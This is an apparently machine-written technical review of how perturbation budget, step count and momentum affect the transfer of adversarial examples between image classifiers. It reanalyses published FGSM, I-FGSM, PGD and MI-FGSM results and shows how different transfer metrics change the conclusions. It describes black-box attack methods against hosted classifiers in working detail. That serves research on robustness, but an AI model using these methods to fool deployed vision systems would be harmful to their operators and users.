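# How perturbation size and iteration count change the transfer of adversarial examples between image classifiers

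## Budget, steps and the ways of counting a transfer

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks that take the brightness values of an image's pixels and return a probability for each label on a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs of various objects until AlexNet, then a leading network, labelled them all as ostriches.

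They also noticed that the altered images often fooled networks other than the one they had attacked, an effect now called transfer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they made adversarial examples on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. A smaller network, with 100 units in each layer, misclassified 20.3% of them. The smaller network made no errors on images altered with random noise of a larger average size. How often transfer happens depends partly on how far the attacker lets each pixel change and how many optimisation steps the attacker takes.

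### Why an attacker needs transfer

The usual attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss, which is a score of how wrong its answer is. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. Computing it requires the network's architecture and weights. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) points out that an attacker has neither when the classifier runs on somebody else's server. But the attacker can train or download another classifier for the same task, use its gradients to make adversarial images, and send those images to the server.

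The source model is the classifier that supplies the gradients (many papers call it the "surrogate" or "substitute"), and the target model is the one the attacker hopes to fool. An attack on a model is white-box if the attacker has full access to that model and black-box otherwise.

Papernot and colleagues trained their source model on labels they obtained by querying the target, a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which then misclassified 84.24% of their adversarial examples. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) report that 800 queries were enough to make models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94%. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used existing networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without querying a target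 to build a source model. Their images caused misclassifications by the commercial service Clarifai.com.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as a success, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label. The term "target model" uses "target" in a different sense. Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred readily between ImageNet models, while targeted ones made by existing methods almost never led another model to predict the chosen label.

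### What a budget of 4, 8 or 16 allows

The size of the perturbation must be limited, or the attack becomes trivial. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) notes that an attacker who can shift every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

Write x for the clean image, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation, a list of N numbers with one entry per pixel and colour channel. Two norms measure its size:

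L∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²)

The L∞ norm is the largest single change, however many pixels share it. The L2 norm adds up the changes over the whole image. Most transfer experiments cap the L∞ norm at a perturbation budget ε. Digital images usually store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and ε is in those units unless a paper rescales pixels to run from 0 to 1, in which case the same budget of 8 appears as 8/255. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, N is 268,203, and the three usual budgets come to this:

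| Budget ε | Share of full range | Values open to a pixel at 120 | Values open to a pixel at 250 | L2 norm if every value moves by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6% | 116 to 124 | 246 to 254 | about 2,070 |
| 8 | 3.1% | 112 to 128 | 242 to 255 | about 4,140 |
| 16 | 6.3% | 104 to 136 | 234 to 255 | about 8,290 |

The last column is ε√N, which *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) uses to set comparable limits in the two norms. The norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Changing one value from 0 to 255 gives an L∞ norm and an L2 norm of 255. Changing every value by 4 gives an L∞ norm of only 4, but an L2 norm eight times that of the single-value change. Liu and colleagues divide the L2 norm by √N, which gives a root-mean-square change in pixel units that does not grow with the size of the image.

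A customary upper limit on the perturbation budget is 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tried budgets from 2 to 128 and kept to 16 or less in later experiments, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. Budgets are hard to compare across datasets, though. Mądry and colleagues allowed about 77 (0.3 of the full range) on MNIST digits, but only 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

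### One step, many steps and a random start

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Let J(x, y) be the loss for image x with correct label y. It is usually the cross-entropy, −log p(y|x), which rises as the probability of the correct label falls. FGSM computes the gradient ∇J once and takes one step:

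x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is zero), so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The attacker then clips the pixel values to the range 0 to 255.

The L∞ limit is the reason for this. If the loss were a linear function near x, a perturbation δ would raise it by the sum of δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the loss gradient with respect to pixel value i. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full permitted size ε, and the total rise is then ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the output of a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m can shift by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while the L∞ norm stays at ε.

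The FGSM step is the exact worst case for logistic regression, which is linear, but only an approximation for a deep network, and the approximation gets worse as ε grows. FGSM therefore fails on many images even against its own source model. When Kurakin and colleagues tested it on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, it cut accuracy by about half at the smallest ε, and accuracy stayed near that level up to ε = 32.

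The same paper introduced the basic iterative method, which most later papers call I-FGSM. It starts from the clean image, x₀ = x, and repeats a smaller step of size α, computing a new gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) ), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

For each pixel value the clipping function enforces both limits at once, where z is the value after the step:

Clip(z) = min{ 255, x + ε, max{ 0, x − ε, z } }

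With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 250 can take values from 242 to 255. Three upward steps bring it to 252, 254 and then 255, the maximum pixel value. If the gradient changes sign at the fourth step, the pixel goes back to 253.

Because of such reversals, I-FGSM can finish with many pixels changed by much less than ε. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, except those that are clipped at 0 or 255 or have a zero gradient. Two attacks with the same ε can therefore produce perturbations with quite different L2 norms.

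Projected gradient descent, PGD, is nearly the same procedure. After each step it projects the image onto the set of permitted images, that is, it moves to the nearest permitted one, and under an L∞ limit this projection is just the clipping above. Mądry and colleagues, who made PGD the standard attack for testing defences, describe multi-step FGSM as "essentially" PGD. The difference is in where they start, at a random point inside the budget:

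x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly from −ε to ε

They restarted the attack many times from such points and found that the loss levelled off after a few steps, at similar values each time. These losses were measured on the source model, so they don't show what the same steps do to a different network. *Torchattacks* (2020) and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) both list the random start as an option of PGD. Without it, PGD under an L∞ limit is I-FGSM, so readers can't tell from the name PGD alone which of the two attacks a paper's researchers ran.

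The L2 version of the fast gradient method steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε, rather than along its sign, and it also has an iterative form. Least-likely-class attacks, also from Kurakin and colleagues, lower the loss for the label to which the source model assigns the lowest probability, instead of raising the loss for the correct label. A study can still score them as untargeted by counting any wrong label as a success. Optimisation-based attacks, the oldest kind, balance perturbation size against the loss in a single objective. They don't guarantee a particular L∞ norm, so Dong and colleagues left them out of their comparisons at a fixed budget.

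### Two rules for the step size

An attacker who chooses ε and T still has to choose α, and two rules are common.

One convention sets the step size to α = ε/T, where ε is the perturbation budget and T is the number of iterations. The step lengths add up to ε, so no pixel can exceed the budget and clipping to it is unnecessary. With T = 1, the rule gives FGSM. Dong and colleagues use this rule to define their attack, and *Adapting Step-size* (2023) follows them with ε = 16 and T = 10, which gives α = 1.6.

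The other rule fixes the step size α and clips the image to keep it within the budget. In both of their 2016 papers, Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model against 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, so without clipping a pixel could move by up to 14, nearly twice the budget.

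For ε = 16 the two rules compare as follows:

| Steps T | α = ε/T | Total distance covered | Fixed α | Total distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 16 | 2 | 100 |

Under α = ε/T, a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. Under a fixed α of 2, a pixel cannot reach the edge in fewer than 8 steps, but in 50 steps it has time to reach the edge, move away and return. Adding steps therefore changes the attack differently under each rule, which will matter when results on step count conflict.

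Dong and colleagues defined their attack with a step size of α = ε/T but fixed α at 1 when they varied ε from 1 to 40, so their step count rose with the budget. The step count also rises with the budget under the Kurakin rule. In both cases, a curve of transfer against ε shows the joint effect of a larger budget and more steps.

### Three ways to count

The conditional transfer rate is the share of the examples that fool the source model that also fool the target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used it in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* when they found that one-step examples transfer better than iterative ones. From 1,000 images, they kept those that the source model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, then counted how many of the attacked versions the target also misclassified.

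The target error rate is the share of all attacked images that the target misclassifies, whether or not the attack fooled the source. It includes mistakes that the target would have made anyway. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attacked 10,000 random ImageNet images and found that one-step examples made on Inception v4 gave Inception v3 an error rate of 43.8%. Inception v3 already had an error rate of 22.0% on clean images, so roughly half of the 43.8% is not evidence of transfer.

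Some researchers remove those ordinary mistakes by reporting a success rate only on images that all the models classify correctly when clean. Dong and colleagues chose 1,000 such images, and Liu and colleagues chose 100 that all five of their networks got right. Liu and colleagues report the target's accuracy, so a lower number in their tables means more transfer. Every error in such a sample comes from the perturbation, but the sample over-represents easy images. This success rate, like the target error rate, also still counts images on which the attack failed against the source.

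All three measures also depend on what counts as an error. Under top-1 scoring, the classifier errs if its most probable label is wrong, while under top-5 scoring it errs only if the correct label is not among its five most probable labels.

An invented example shows how much the denominator can matter. Two attacks each alter the same 1,000 images, which both models classify correctly when clean. Attack A fools the source on 500 images, and the target on 300 of those and none of the other 500. Attack B fools the source on all 1,000 and the target on 400.

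| | Source fooled | Target fooled | Conditional transfer rate | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 500 | 300 | 60% | 30% |
| Attack B | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 40% |

A transfers better by the conditional rate, but B transfers better by the share of all images. Kurakin and colleagues link the conditional rate to an attacker who tests each example on the source model first and sends only those that work. That attacker does better with A if there are plenty of images to choose from. An attacker who has to alter these particular 1,000 images does better with B.

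The label on a published figure does not always make clear which measure was used. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines "fooling rate" in its list of terms as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies, and a page later as the conditional rate. Attack A's fooling rate is 30% under the first definition and 60% under the second.

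## Inception models on ImageNet, 2016: one step transfers better than many

The first paper on adversarial examples included evidence that larger perturbations transfer more often. Szegedy and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST, two on one half of the training images and the third on the other half. For each network they searched for the smallest perturbations that fooled it, which had a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 of the brightness range. The other two networks misclassified between 5.1% and 26.2% of these images. When the researchers enlarged the same perturbations to 0.1 without changing their direction, the error rates rose to between 22% and 98%. Random noise of that size caused errors on less than 3% of images. Transfer also rose with perturbation size under FGSM. Papernot and colleagues attacked an MNIST network through a source model with the same architecture,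 and the target's error rate rose from 22% at ε = 0.25 of the range to 85% at ε = 0.5. With source models of other architectures, the error rate levelled off between 72% and 80%, and raising ε above 0.4 added little.

In a paper from the same month as the Inception experiment, Liu and colleagues also found that larger changes transfer better on ImageNet. They made adversarial images with an iterative optimiser and set the size of the change by adjusting its step length. Images with small and large changes all fooled the source model. The other networks still correctly classified 84% to 100% of the images with a root-mean-square change of 1.2 to 1.6, but only 5% to 39% of those with a change of about 23.

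Their tables also allow an early comparison of one step with many, at a root-mean-square change of about 23 and with the same loss. Averaged over the 20 pairs of different networks, the target network correctly classified 20.4% of the images made with 100 optimiser steps, 17.6% of those made with a single step along the gradient itself, and 26.5% of those made with FGSM, which also takes a single step. Lower accuracy means better transfer, so the single gradient step transferred slightly better than the 100-step attack, and FGSM transferred worse.

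### Four networks and three attacks

The usual source for the claim that one-step examples transfer better is a short part of *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a paper mostly about training ImageNet classifiers on adversarial examples as a defence.

Kurakin and colleagues used four networks from the Inception family, a line of image classifiers from Google. Networks A and B are both Inception v3 and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Network C is Inception v3 with a different activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input. Network D is Inception v4, a later design. The researchers trained each network from scratch, so no two share weights, but A, B and C have nearly the same architecture.

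Each combination of source, target and attack used 1,000 randomly chosen test images and a perturbation budget of ε = 16. The three attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method (I-FGSM) and an iterative least-likely-class attack. Both iterative attacks took 20 steps of size 1. A pixel must move a net 16 steps in one direction to reach the edge of the budget, so it ends there only if at least 18 of its 20 steps go that way. FGSM moves nearly every pixel there in one step.

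Network B misclassified 56% of the FGSM images that fooled network A, compared with 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. These are conditional transfer rates with top-1 scoring. FGSM images transferred more often than basic iterative ones in all 12 pairs of different networks, by 10 to 21 percentage points. The pair people usually quote, A to B, has the smallest gap. The average rates over all pairs are 54% for FGSM, 39% for the basic iterative method and 12% for the least-likely-class attack.

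The difference of 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error is roughly 3 points, based on about 430 images that fooled A under FGSM and about 560 that did under the basic iterative method. The other 11 pairs differ in the same direction.

Of the three attacks, those that fooled the source model more often transferred less well. FGSM fooled its source model least often, while the least-likely-class attack did so more than 99% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the two abilities might be inversely related, and that perhaps "iterative methods tend to overfit to specific network parameters", but said they had not studied the matter further. In the abstract, they more confidently call single-step attacks the best choice for black-box attacks. Researchers did not develop the overfitting idea more fully until the following year.

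The least-likely-class result is weak evidence for that idea, because the attack takes 20 steps to FGSM's one and also aims for one particular wrong label. Aiming for the label to which the source model assigns the lowest probability may transfer poorly even in a single step. A one-step least-likely-class attack would separate the effect of the target from that of iteration, but the published transfer table does not include one. The fall from 56% to 13% therefore cannot be attributed to iteration alone. Only the comparison between FGSM and the basic iterative method holds the objective fixed.

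### The same attacks counted over all images

In an appendix, Kurakin and colleagues also give the target error rate. For A and B, the two measures compare as follows:

| Source A, target B, ε = 16 | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error rate, top-1 | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Conditional transfer rate, top-1 | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Target error rate, top-1 | 52% | 51% | 32% |
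| Source error rate, top-5 | 46% | 76% | 94% |
| Conditional transfer rate, top-5 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Target error rate, top-5 | 28% | 17% | 12% |

By top-1 target error, FGSM beats the basic iterative method by one percentage point, which is less than the sampling error for 1,000 images. An attacker who had to alter every image would have done about equally well with either. The least-likely-class attack still does much worse, with an error of 32%, compared with the roughly 22% of clean images that B already gets wrong.

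The two measures disagree because the basic iterative method fools the source more often. Like B, A misclassifies roughly 22% of the images before any attack. Suppose that A also gets these images wrong afterwards. This is plausible, since both attacks push the image away from its correct label, but the paper does not report it. Then FGSM newly fools A on 65 − 22 = 43% of all images, and the basic iterative method on 78 − 22 = 56%. Multiplying by the conditional rates gives the share of all images that are newly wrong on A and also wrong on B:

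FGSM: 0.43 × 0.56 ≈ 24%

Basic iterative: 0.56 × 0.46 ≈ 26%

The basic iterative method produced at least as many transferable examples as FGSM. Its conditional rate was lower because it fooled A on a further 13% of the images, which enlarged the denominator. If it had transferred exactly as many images as FGSM, its conditional rate would have been 24/56, or 43%, which is below the observed 46%. For this pair, the larger denominator could explain the whole drop from 56% to 46%, without any overfitting. Images that only the iterative method can make A misclassify are presumably also harder to make B misclassify.

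The two shares do not measure transfer alone, because the filter uses only the source model's results. If A classified the clean image correctly and B did not, the image can still count as transferred. The conditional rate also leaves out images that fooled B but not A. Under FGSM, B misclassified 52% of images, and A misclassified 24% that it had classified correctly when clean. A's clean errors account for at most another 22%, so on at least about 6% of images, B was wrong and A was still right. For the basic iterative method, the corresponding minimum is about 3%.

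The near-tie does not extend to every pair, as the same calculation shows for four of them:

| Source and target | Conditional rate: FGSM / basic iterative | Target error rate: FGSM / basic iterative | Newly wrong on source, wrong on target: FGSM / basic iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 56% / 46% | 52% / 51% | 24% / 26% |
| B to A | 58% / 41% | 52% / 50% | 26% / 23% |
| A to D | 47% / 33% | 45% / 42% | 20% / 18% |
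| C to D | 52% / 32% | 50% / 40% | 25% / 17% |

The first two columns of figures come from Kurakin and colleagues, and the last is calculated from them using a clean error of 22%. From source C to target D, FGSM transfers about 50% more images than the basic iterative method. A larger denominator cannot explain that difference. If the iterative method had matched FGSM's 25% of images, its conditional rate would have been 48% instead of 32%. The target error rate is higher for FGSM in all 12 pairs, by between 1 and 10 points, and averages 50.8%, compared with 46.2% for the basic iterative method. The one-step advantage therefore averages less than 5 points, whereas the conditional rates suggest 15.

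Top-5 scoring favours FGSM more strongly. From A to B, the target error rate is 28% under FGSM and 17% under the basic iterative method, against a clean error of about 6%. By the calculation above, 20% of all images are newly wrong on A and also wrong on B under FGSM, and about half that under the basic iterative method, even though FGSM fools A on far fewer images.

The gap between top-1 and top-5 error helps to explain this. On A, its source network, the basic iterative method has a top-1 error of 78% and a top-5 error of 76%, so when it succeeds it nearly always pushes the correct label out of the top five. On B, its top-1 error is 51% but its top-5 error is only 17%, so in many of the errors it causes there, the correct label is still among the five most probable. FGSM's top-5 error falls less, from 46% on A to 28% on B. This pattern is more consistent than the top-1 rates with the suggestion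 that later steps exploit something particular to the source.

The choice of measure also affects the paper's practical conclusion. Training on one-step examples protected an Inception v3 network against one-step attacks but not against iterative ones. At ε = 16, the defended network kept a top-1 accuracy of 73.9% under a one-step least-likely-class attack but only 23.2% under the basic iterative method. Kurakin and colleagues argued that the low transfer of iterative examples gives some indirect protection against attackers without access to the model. Results for the iterative least-likely-class attack support this view by either measure. For the basic iterative method, at least between two ordinary Inception v3 networks, the protection is slight if an attacker sends every altered image.

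### Doubling the budget from 8 to 16

Kurakin and colleagues varied the perturbation size ε for two Inception v3 networks with different starting weights, and the conditional transfer rate rose with ε for every attack. Between ε = 8 and ε = 16, the number of examples that fooled the source model grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target model grew by more than 20%. With that growth, a conditional rate of 56% at ε = 16 would mean at most about 47% at ε = 8.

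FGSM's rise is due to ε alone, but the iterative attacks also doubled their steps, from 10 at ε = 8 to 20 at ε = 16. If extra steps reduce transfer, the larger ε more than offset the reduction.

Against the source model itself, a larger budget did not always help. Under the one-step least-likely-class attack, the top-1 accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 changed as follows:

| Budget ε | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
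|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy of the attacked model | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

The attack was weaker at ε = 16 than at 4 or 8. A deeper version of the network showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 33.5%, 30.0%, 30.0% and 31.6% at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16. The linear approximation behind one-step attacks worsens as ε grows, which would explain this. In another of the paper's tables, FGSM did improve steadily with ε, but accuracy fell only from 40.7% at ε = 2 to 36.7% at ε = 16.

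Transfer rises with perturbation budget on average over many images, but a particular image can fool the target model at one budget and fail at a larger one. Liu and colleagues moved one image along the gradient of VGG-16, an older and simpler convolutional network, and tested it on ResNet-152, a much deeper one. The image fooled ResNet-152 in four separate intervals of distance, and the network classified it correctly between them.

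### Later tests of the one-step advantage

The 2016 experiment covered four related networks, one step count and, in the main comparison, one perturbation budget, so it matters how broadly later work has tested the result. Later papers often treat it as settled. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025), for example, states that earlier work has "proved" that iterative methods are stronger against the source model but transfer less well.

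*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports the widest early test, which compared 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, ranging from AlexNet, with 8 layers, to DenseNets, with more than 160. Each network served as a source for every other, giving 306 pairs. The researchers started from 1,000 random images, removed those that the source model misclassified before any perturbation, and counted how many perturbed images the target misclassified, including those that had failed to fool the source. FGSM examples transferred as well as or better than I-FGSM examples. I-FGSM examples usually transferred better with fewer iterations, and examples from both attacks transferred better with a larger ε.

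This is a useful addition to the Inception result because both attacks' rates have the same denominator, so a larger denominator cannot lower the stronger attack's rate. The one-step advantage therefore does not depend on keeping only the examples that fool the source.

However, the settings differed from the earlier ones. Su and colleagues give transfer results for I-FGSM at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of the full range, or about 26, 51 and 77 on the scale from 0 to 255. Even the smallest is well above the customary limit of 16. They also set the step size to ε/T, so more iterations tended to make the overall perturbation smaller as well as fit it more closely to the source. The experiment does not separate these two possible causes of the reduced transfer.

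Two optimisation-based attacks ranked below I-FGSM in the same comparison. They do not use up a fixed perturbation budget, so their poor transfer may be due more to perturbation size than to the number of steps. Transfer also depended heavily on the choice of networks. At ε = 0.3, I-FGSM examples almost always transferred between ResNets of different depths and between DenseNets of different depths, but they often transferred much less well between families. Examples made on VGG networks transferred best under every attack. The four Inception networks of 2016 come from a single family, so their transfer rates are a poor guide to transfer between unrelated architectures.

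*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) examines whether adversarial examples made on a neural network also fool classifiers that take a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) as input instead of raw pixels. HOG is a summary of the image, designed by hand long before deep networks became dominant. It divides the image into small cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. The "gradients" in the name are differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not gradients of a loss.

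The source model was VGG16, which the researchers adapted to CIFAR-10 after enlarging the images to 64 by 64 pixels. They ran FGSM, and PGD with a random start and 10 steps of 2/255, at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The targets were four standard classifiers on HOG features. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by the most similar training images, and a decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests. Two support vector machines, one with a straight boundary and one (the kernel version) with a curved boundary, separate classes by keeping the boundary as far as possible from the training examples on either side. Each classifier was tested with eight settings of the HOG summary, seven at 4/255 and one at 8/255. FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD in all 32 cases.

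Two of the settings share the same HOG parameters and differ only in budget:

| Classifier on HOG features | Clean | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 13.9% | 25.9% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 17.7% | 27.2% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 13.2% | 25.8% |

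The figures are accuracies, so lower values mean more transfer. The linear machine's clean accuracy was 41.2% in the 8/255 run. Doubling the perturbation budget increased transfer for both attacks and all four classifiers. PGD used the same step size and 10 steps at both budgets, so this comparison isolates the effect of the budget, unlike the iterative results on Inception. FGSM's lead over PGD also grew with the budget, from 6.6 to 12.0 points for the nearest-neighbour classifier, though it barely changed for the kernel machine.

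Hsain and colleagues describe FGSM's lead over PGD as a reversal of the usual order of attacks. It does reverse the order on the source model, VGG16, where PGD cut accuracy to about 1% and FGSM to about 18%, but for transfer it matches the 2016 results. FGSM also transferred better in their own comparison between two neural networks, cutting AlexNet's accuracy on the same images from 90% to about 77%, while PGD cut it to about 83%. A shallow neural network on HOG features also did worse under FGSM than under PGD in all eight settings. They suggest that PGD exploits features of VGG16 that the HOG summary discards, while FGSM damages the edges that it keeps. They did not test this, and it would not explain the AlexNet result, since AlexNet takes pixels as input.

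The 32 out of 32 result is weaker evidence than 32 independent results would be, because the cases share the same classifiers and mostly the same altered images. All the examples also came from one source model, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment with other random seeds. Another weakness is that the targets had trained on the attacked images. The kernel machine classified 74.3% of the clean versions correctly, but when the researchers tuned it, it classified only about a third of unseen images correctly. Some of the drop in accuracy under attack may therefore come from the loss of memorised answers, and the drops may be larger than they would be on new images. This problem affects both attacks, so it casts more doubt on the size of the drops than on which attack caused the larger one.

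The pattern also appears outside image classification. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) compares FGSM and PGD on malware detectors, with a neural network as the source and a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, as the target. FGSM scored 19.4% higher on the paper's average measure of transfer. The suggested explanation is again that PGD overfits to the source.

A more recent result does not fit a simple rule that fewer steps transfer better. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) tested PGD between networks that classify images of brain tumours, and links a larger step size together with more iterations to stronger and more transferable attacks. One of its settings combines ε = 0.03 with 10 steps of 0.003, which matches the ε/T rule. Larger and more numerous steps would let many more pixels reach the ε limit. Because the step size and the number of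 steps changed together, the result does not show that extra steps alone help.

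## Momentum and the fall from one step to ten, 2017

Kurakin and colleagues had speculated that iterative attacks overfit the source model. Dong and colleagues based an attack on this idea in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, first circulated as *Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum*. The attack takes many steps, as I-FGSM does, but keeps their direction more stable. In most of their tests on networks other than the source model, it succeeded more than twice as often as I-FGSM.

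### A running sum of gradients

I-FGSM steps along the sign of the latest gradient and forgets the earlier ones. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, MI-FGSM, steps along the sign of a running sum g, which starts at zero:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum is kept at each step. Dong and colleagues noticed that the scale of the gradients varied between iterations, so they divide each gradient by its L1 norm ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Without this division, a single large gradient could dominate the sum. The division does not change the relative sizes of the entries within a gradient, so a pixel's large gradient at one step can still outweigh several small gradients of the opposite sign at later steps, which cannot happen in I-FGSM.

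The attack reduces to I-FGSM when μ = 0 and to FGSM when T = 1, as *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) explains in its comparison of the family.

An invented example shows how the sum affects one pixel. Suppose ε = 16 and T = 4, so α = 4, and the pixel's normalised gradients over the four steps are +4, −1, −1 and +2 in some small unit, whichever attack is running.

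| Attack | Running sum after each step | Moves | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (μ = 0) | 4, −1, −1, 2 | +4, −4, −4, +4 | 0 |
| MI-FGSM, μ = 0.5 | 4, 1, −0.5, 1.75 | +4, +4, −4, +4 | 8 |
| MI-FGSM, μ = 1 | 4, 3, 2, 4 | +4, +4, +4, +4 | 16 |

I-FGSM returns the pixel to where it began, while MI-FGSM with μ = 1 takes it to the edge of the budget.

Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with values of μ from 0 to 2. Transfer to three other networks peaked at around μ = 1, where g is the sum of all the gradients so far. A value above 1 gives older gradients more weight than newer ones. At μ = 2, the first gradient has a weight of 512 in the tenth sum, slightly more than the other nine weights combined. The attack therefore depends heavily on the gradient at the clean image, which is the only one that FGSM uses. That may be why transfer drops as μ rises above 1.

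### Underfitting, overfitting and holes

Dong and colleagues explain the poor transfer of the two older attacks, FGSM and I-FGSM, by analogy with training a model. FGSM's linear approximation is often poor at a budget as large as 16, so the attack "underfits" the source model and fails to fool it on many images. I-FGSM greedily increases the loss at every step and nearly always fools the source model. But it can end at a poor local maximum, where the source model's loss is higher than anywhere nearby for reasons peculiar to that model, which they describe as overfitting.

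Liu and colleagues mapped how five ImageNet networks label images near a photograph of an anemone fish. Each map is a flat slice through the space of possible images, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other along a random direction perpendicular to it. On every map, a central region around the photograph has the correct label, and the boundaries of the five regions lie close together. The regions are narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. An image pushed along that gradient therefore leaves the other networks' correct regions fairly soon too, even though the gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular for most images.

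Only VGG-16's map has a small hole inside the correct region where the network gives a wrong label. An adversarial image in the hole fools VGG-16 but none of the other networks. Liu and colleagues suggest this partly explains why their images with very small changes fooled the source network but rarely transferred. Dong and colleagues extend the explanation to I-FGSM. They argue that its greedy steps lead the image into such holes, while momentum can carry it through them into the larger regions of error that networks share.

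The hole is weak evidence for such a general claim because it appears in one network, around one photograph, on one slice, and the slice follows a single gradient rather than the path of an iterative attack. But if holes are specific to individual networks, an image that has to fool several source models at once should land in fewer holes.

### Ten steps at a budget of 16

The main experiment used four ordinary ImageNet networks as sources: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 (an Inception design with ResNet shortcut connections) and ResNet-152. These four were also targets, along with three adversarially trained networks from Tramèr and colleagues. The budget was 16, and both iterative attacks took T = 10 steps. Success rates are shares of 1,000 images that all the networks classify correctly when clean.

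Adversarial examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of the images with FGSM, 22.8% with I-FGSM and 48.8% with MI-FGSM. I-FGSM almost always fools its source model, so counting only the examples that fool the source would hardly change its 22.8%. The same filter would remove many of FGSM's examples and probably widen its lead over I-FGSM. FGSM leads I-FGSM here even without the filter, whereas the two nearly tied in the 2016 test between two copies of Inception v3.

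I-FGSM beat FGSM in two of the 12 pairs of different ordinary networks. In one of them, from Inception v4 to Inception v3, I-FGSM reached 35.8% and FGSM 32.7%. That gap of 3.1 points on 1,000 images could be chance, so this pair is better read as a tie than as a reversal. Still, the one-step advantage does not hold for every pair in the table.

The fall from one step to ten nearly disappears when the limit is on the L2 norm. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues repeat the experiment with a limit of 16√N, which allows a root-mean-square change of 16, and with steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign. The iterative attack beats the single step in six of the 12 pairs. The average success rates across all 12 are 42.5% for one step, 42.3% for ten and 68.5% for ten with momentum. Each of the ten steps has a tenth of the permitted length, so they add up to the full L2 distance only if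 they all point the same way. The iterative attack therefore matched the single step on average with a smaller perturbation. Against adversarially trained targets, the single step still beat ten plain steps in all 12 pairs, by an average of 33.3% to 21.9%.

MI-FGSM was the best of the three attacks under both norms but was still weak against defended networks under the L∞ limit. It fooled the adversarially trained version of Inception-ResNet v2 on fewer than 16% of images, whichever source supplied the gradients.

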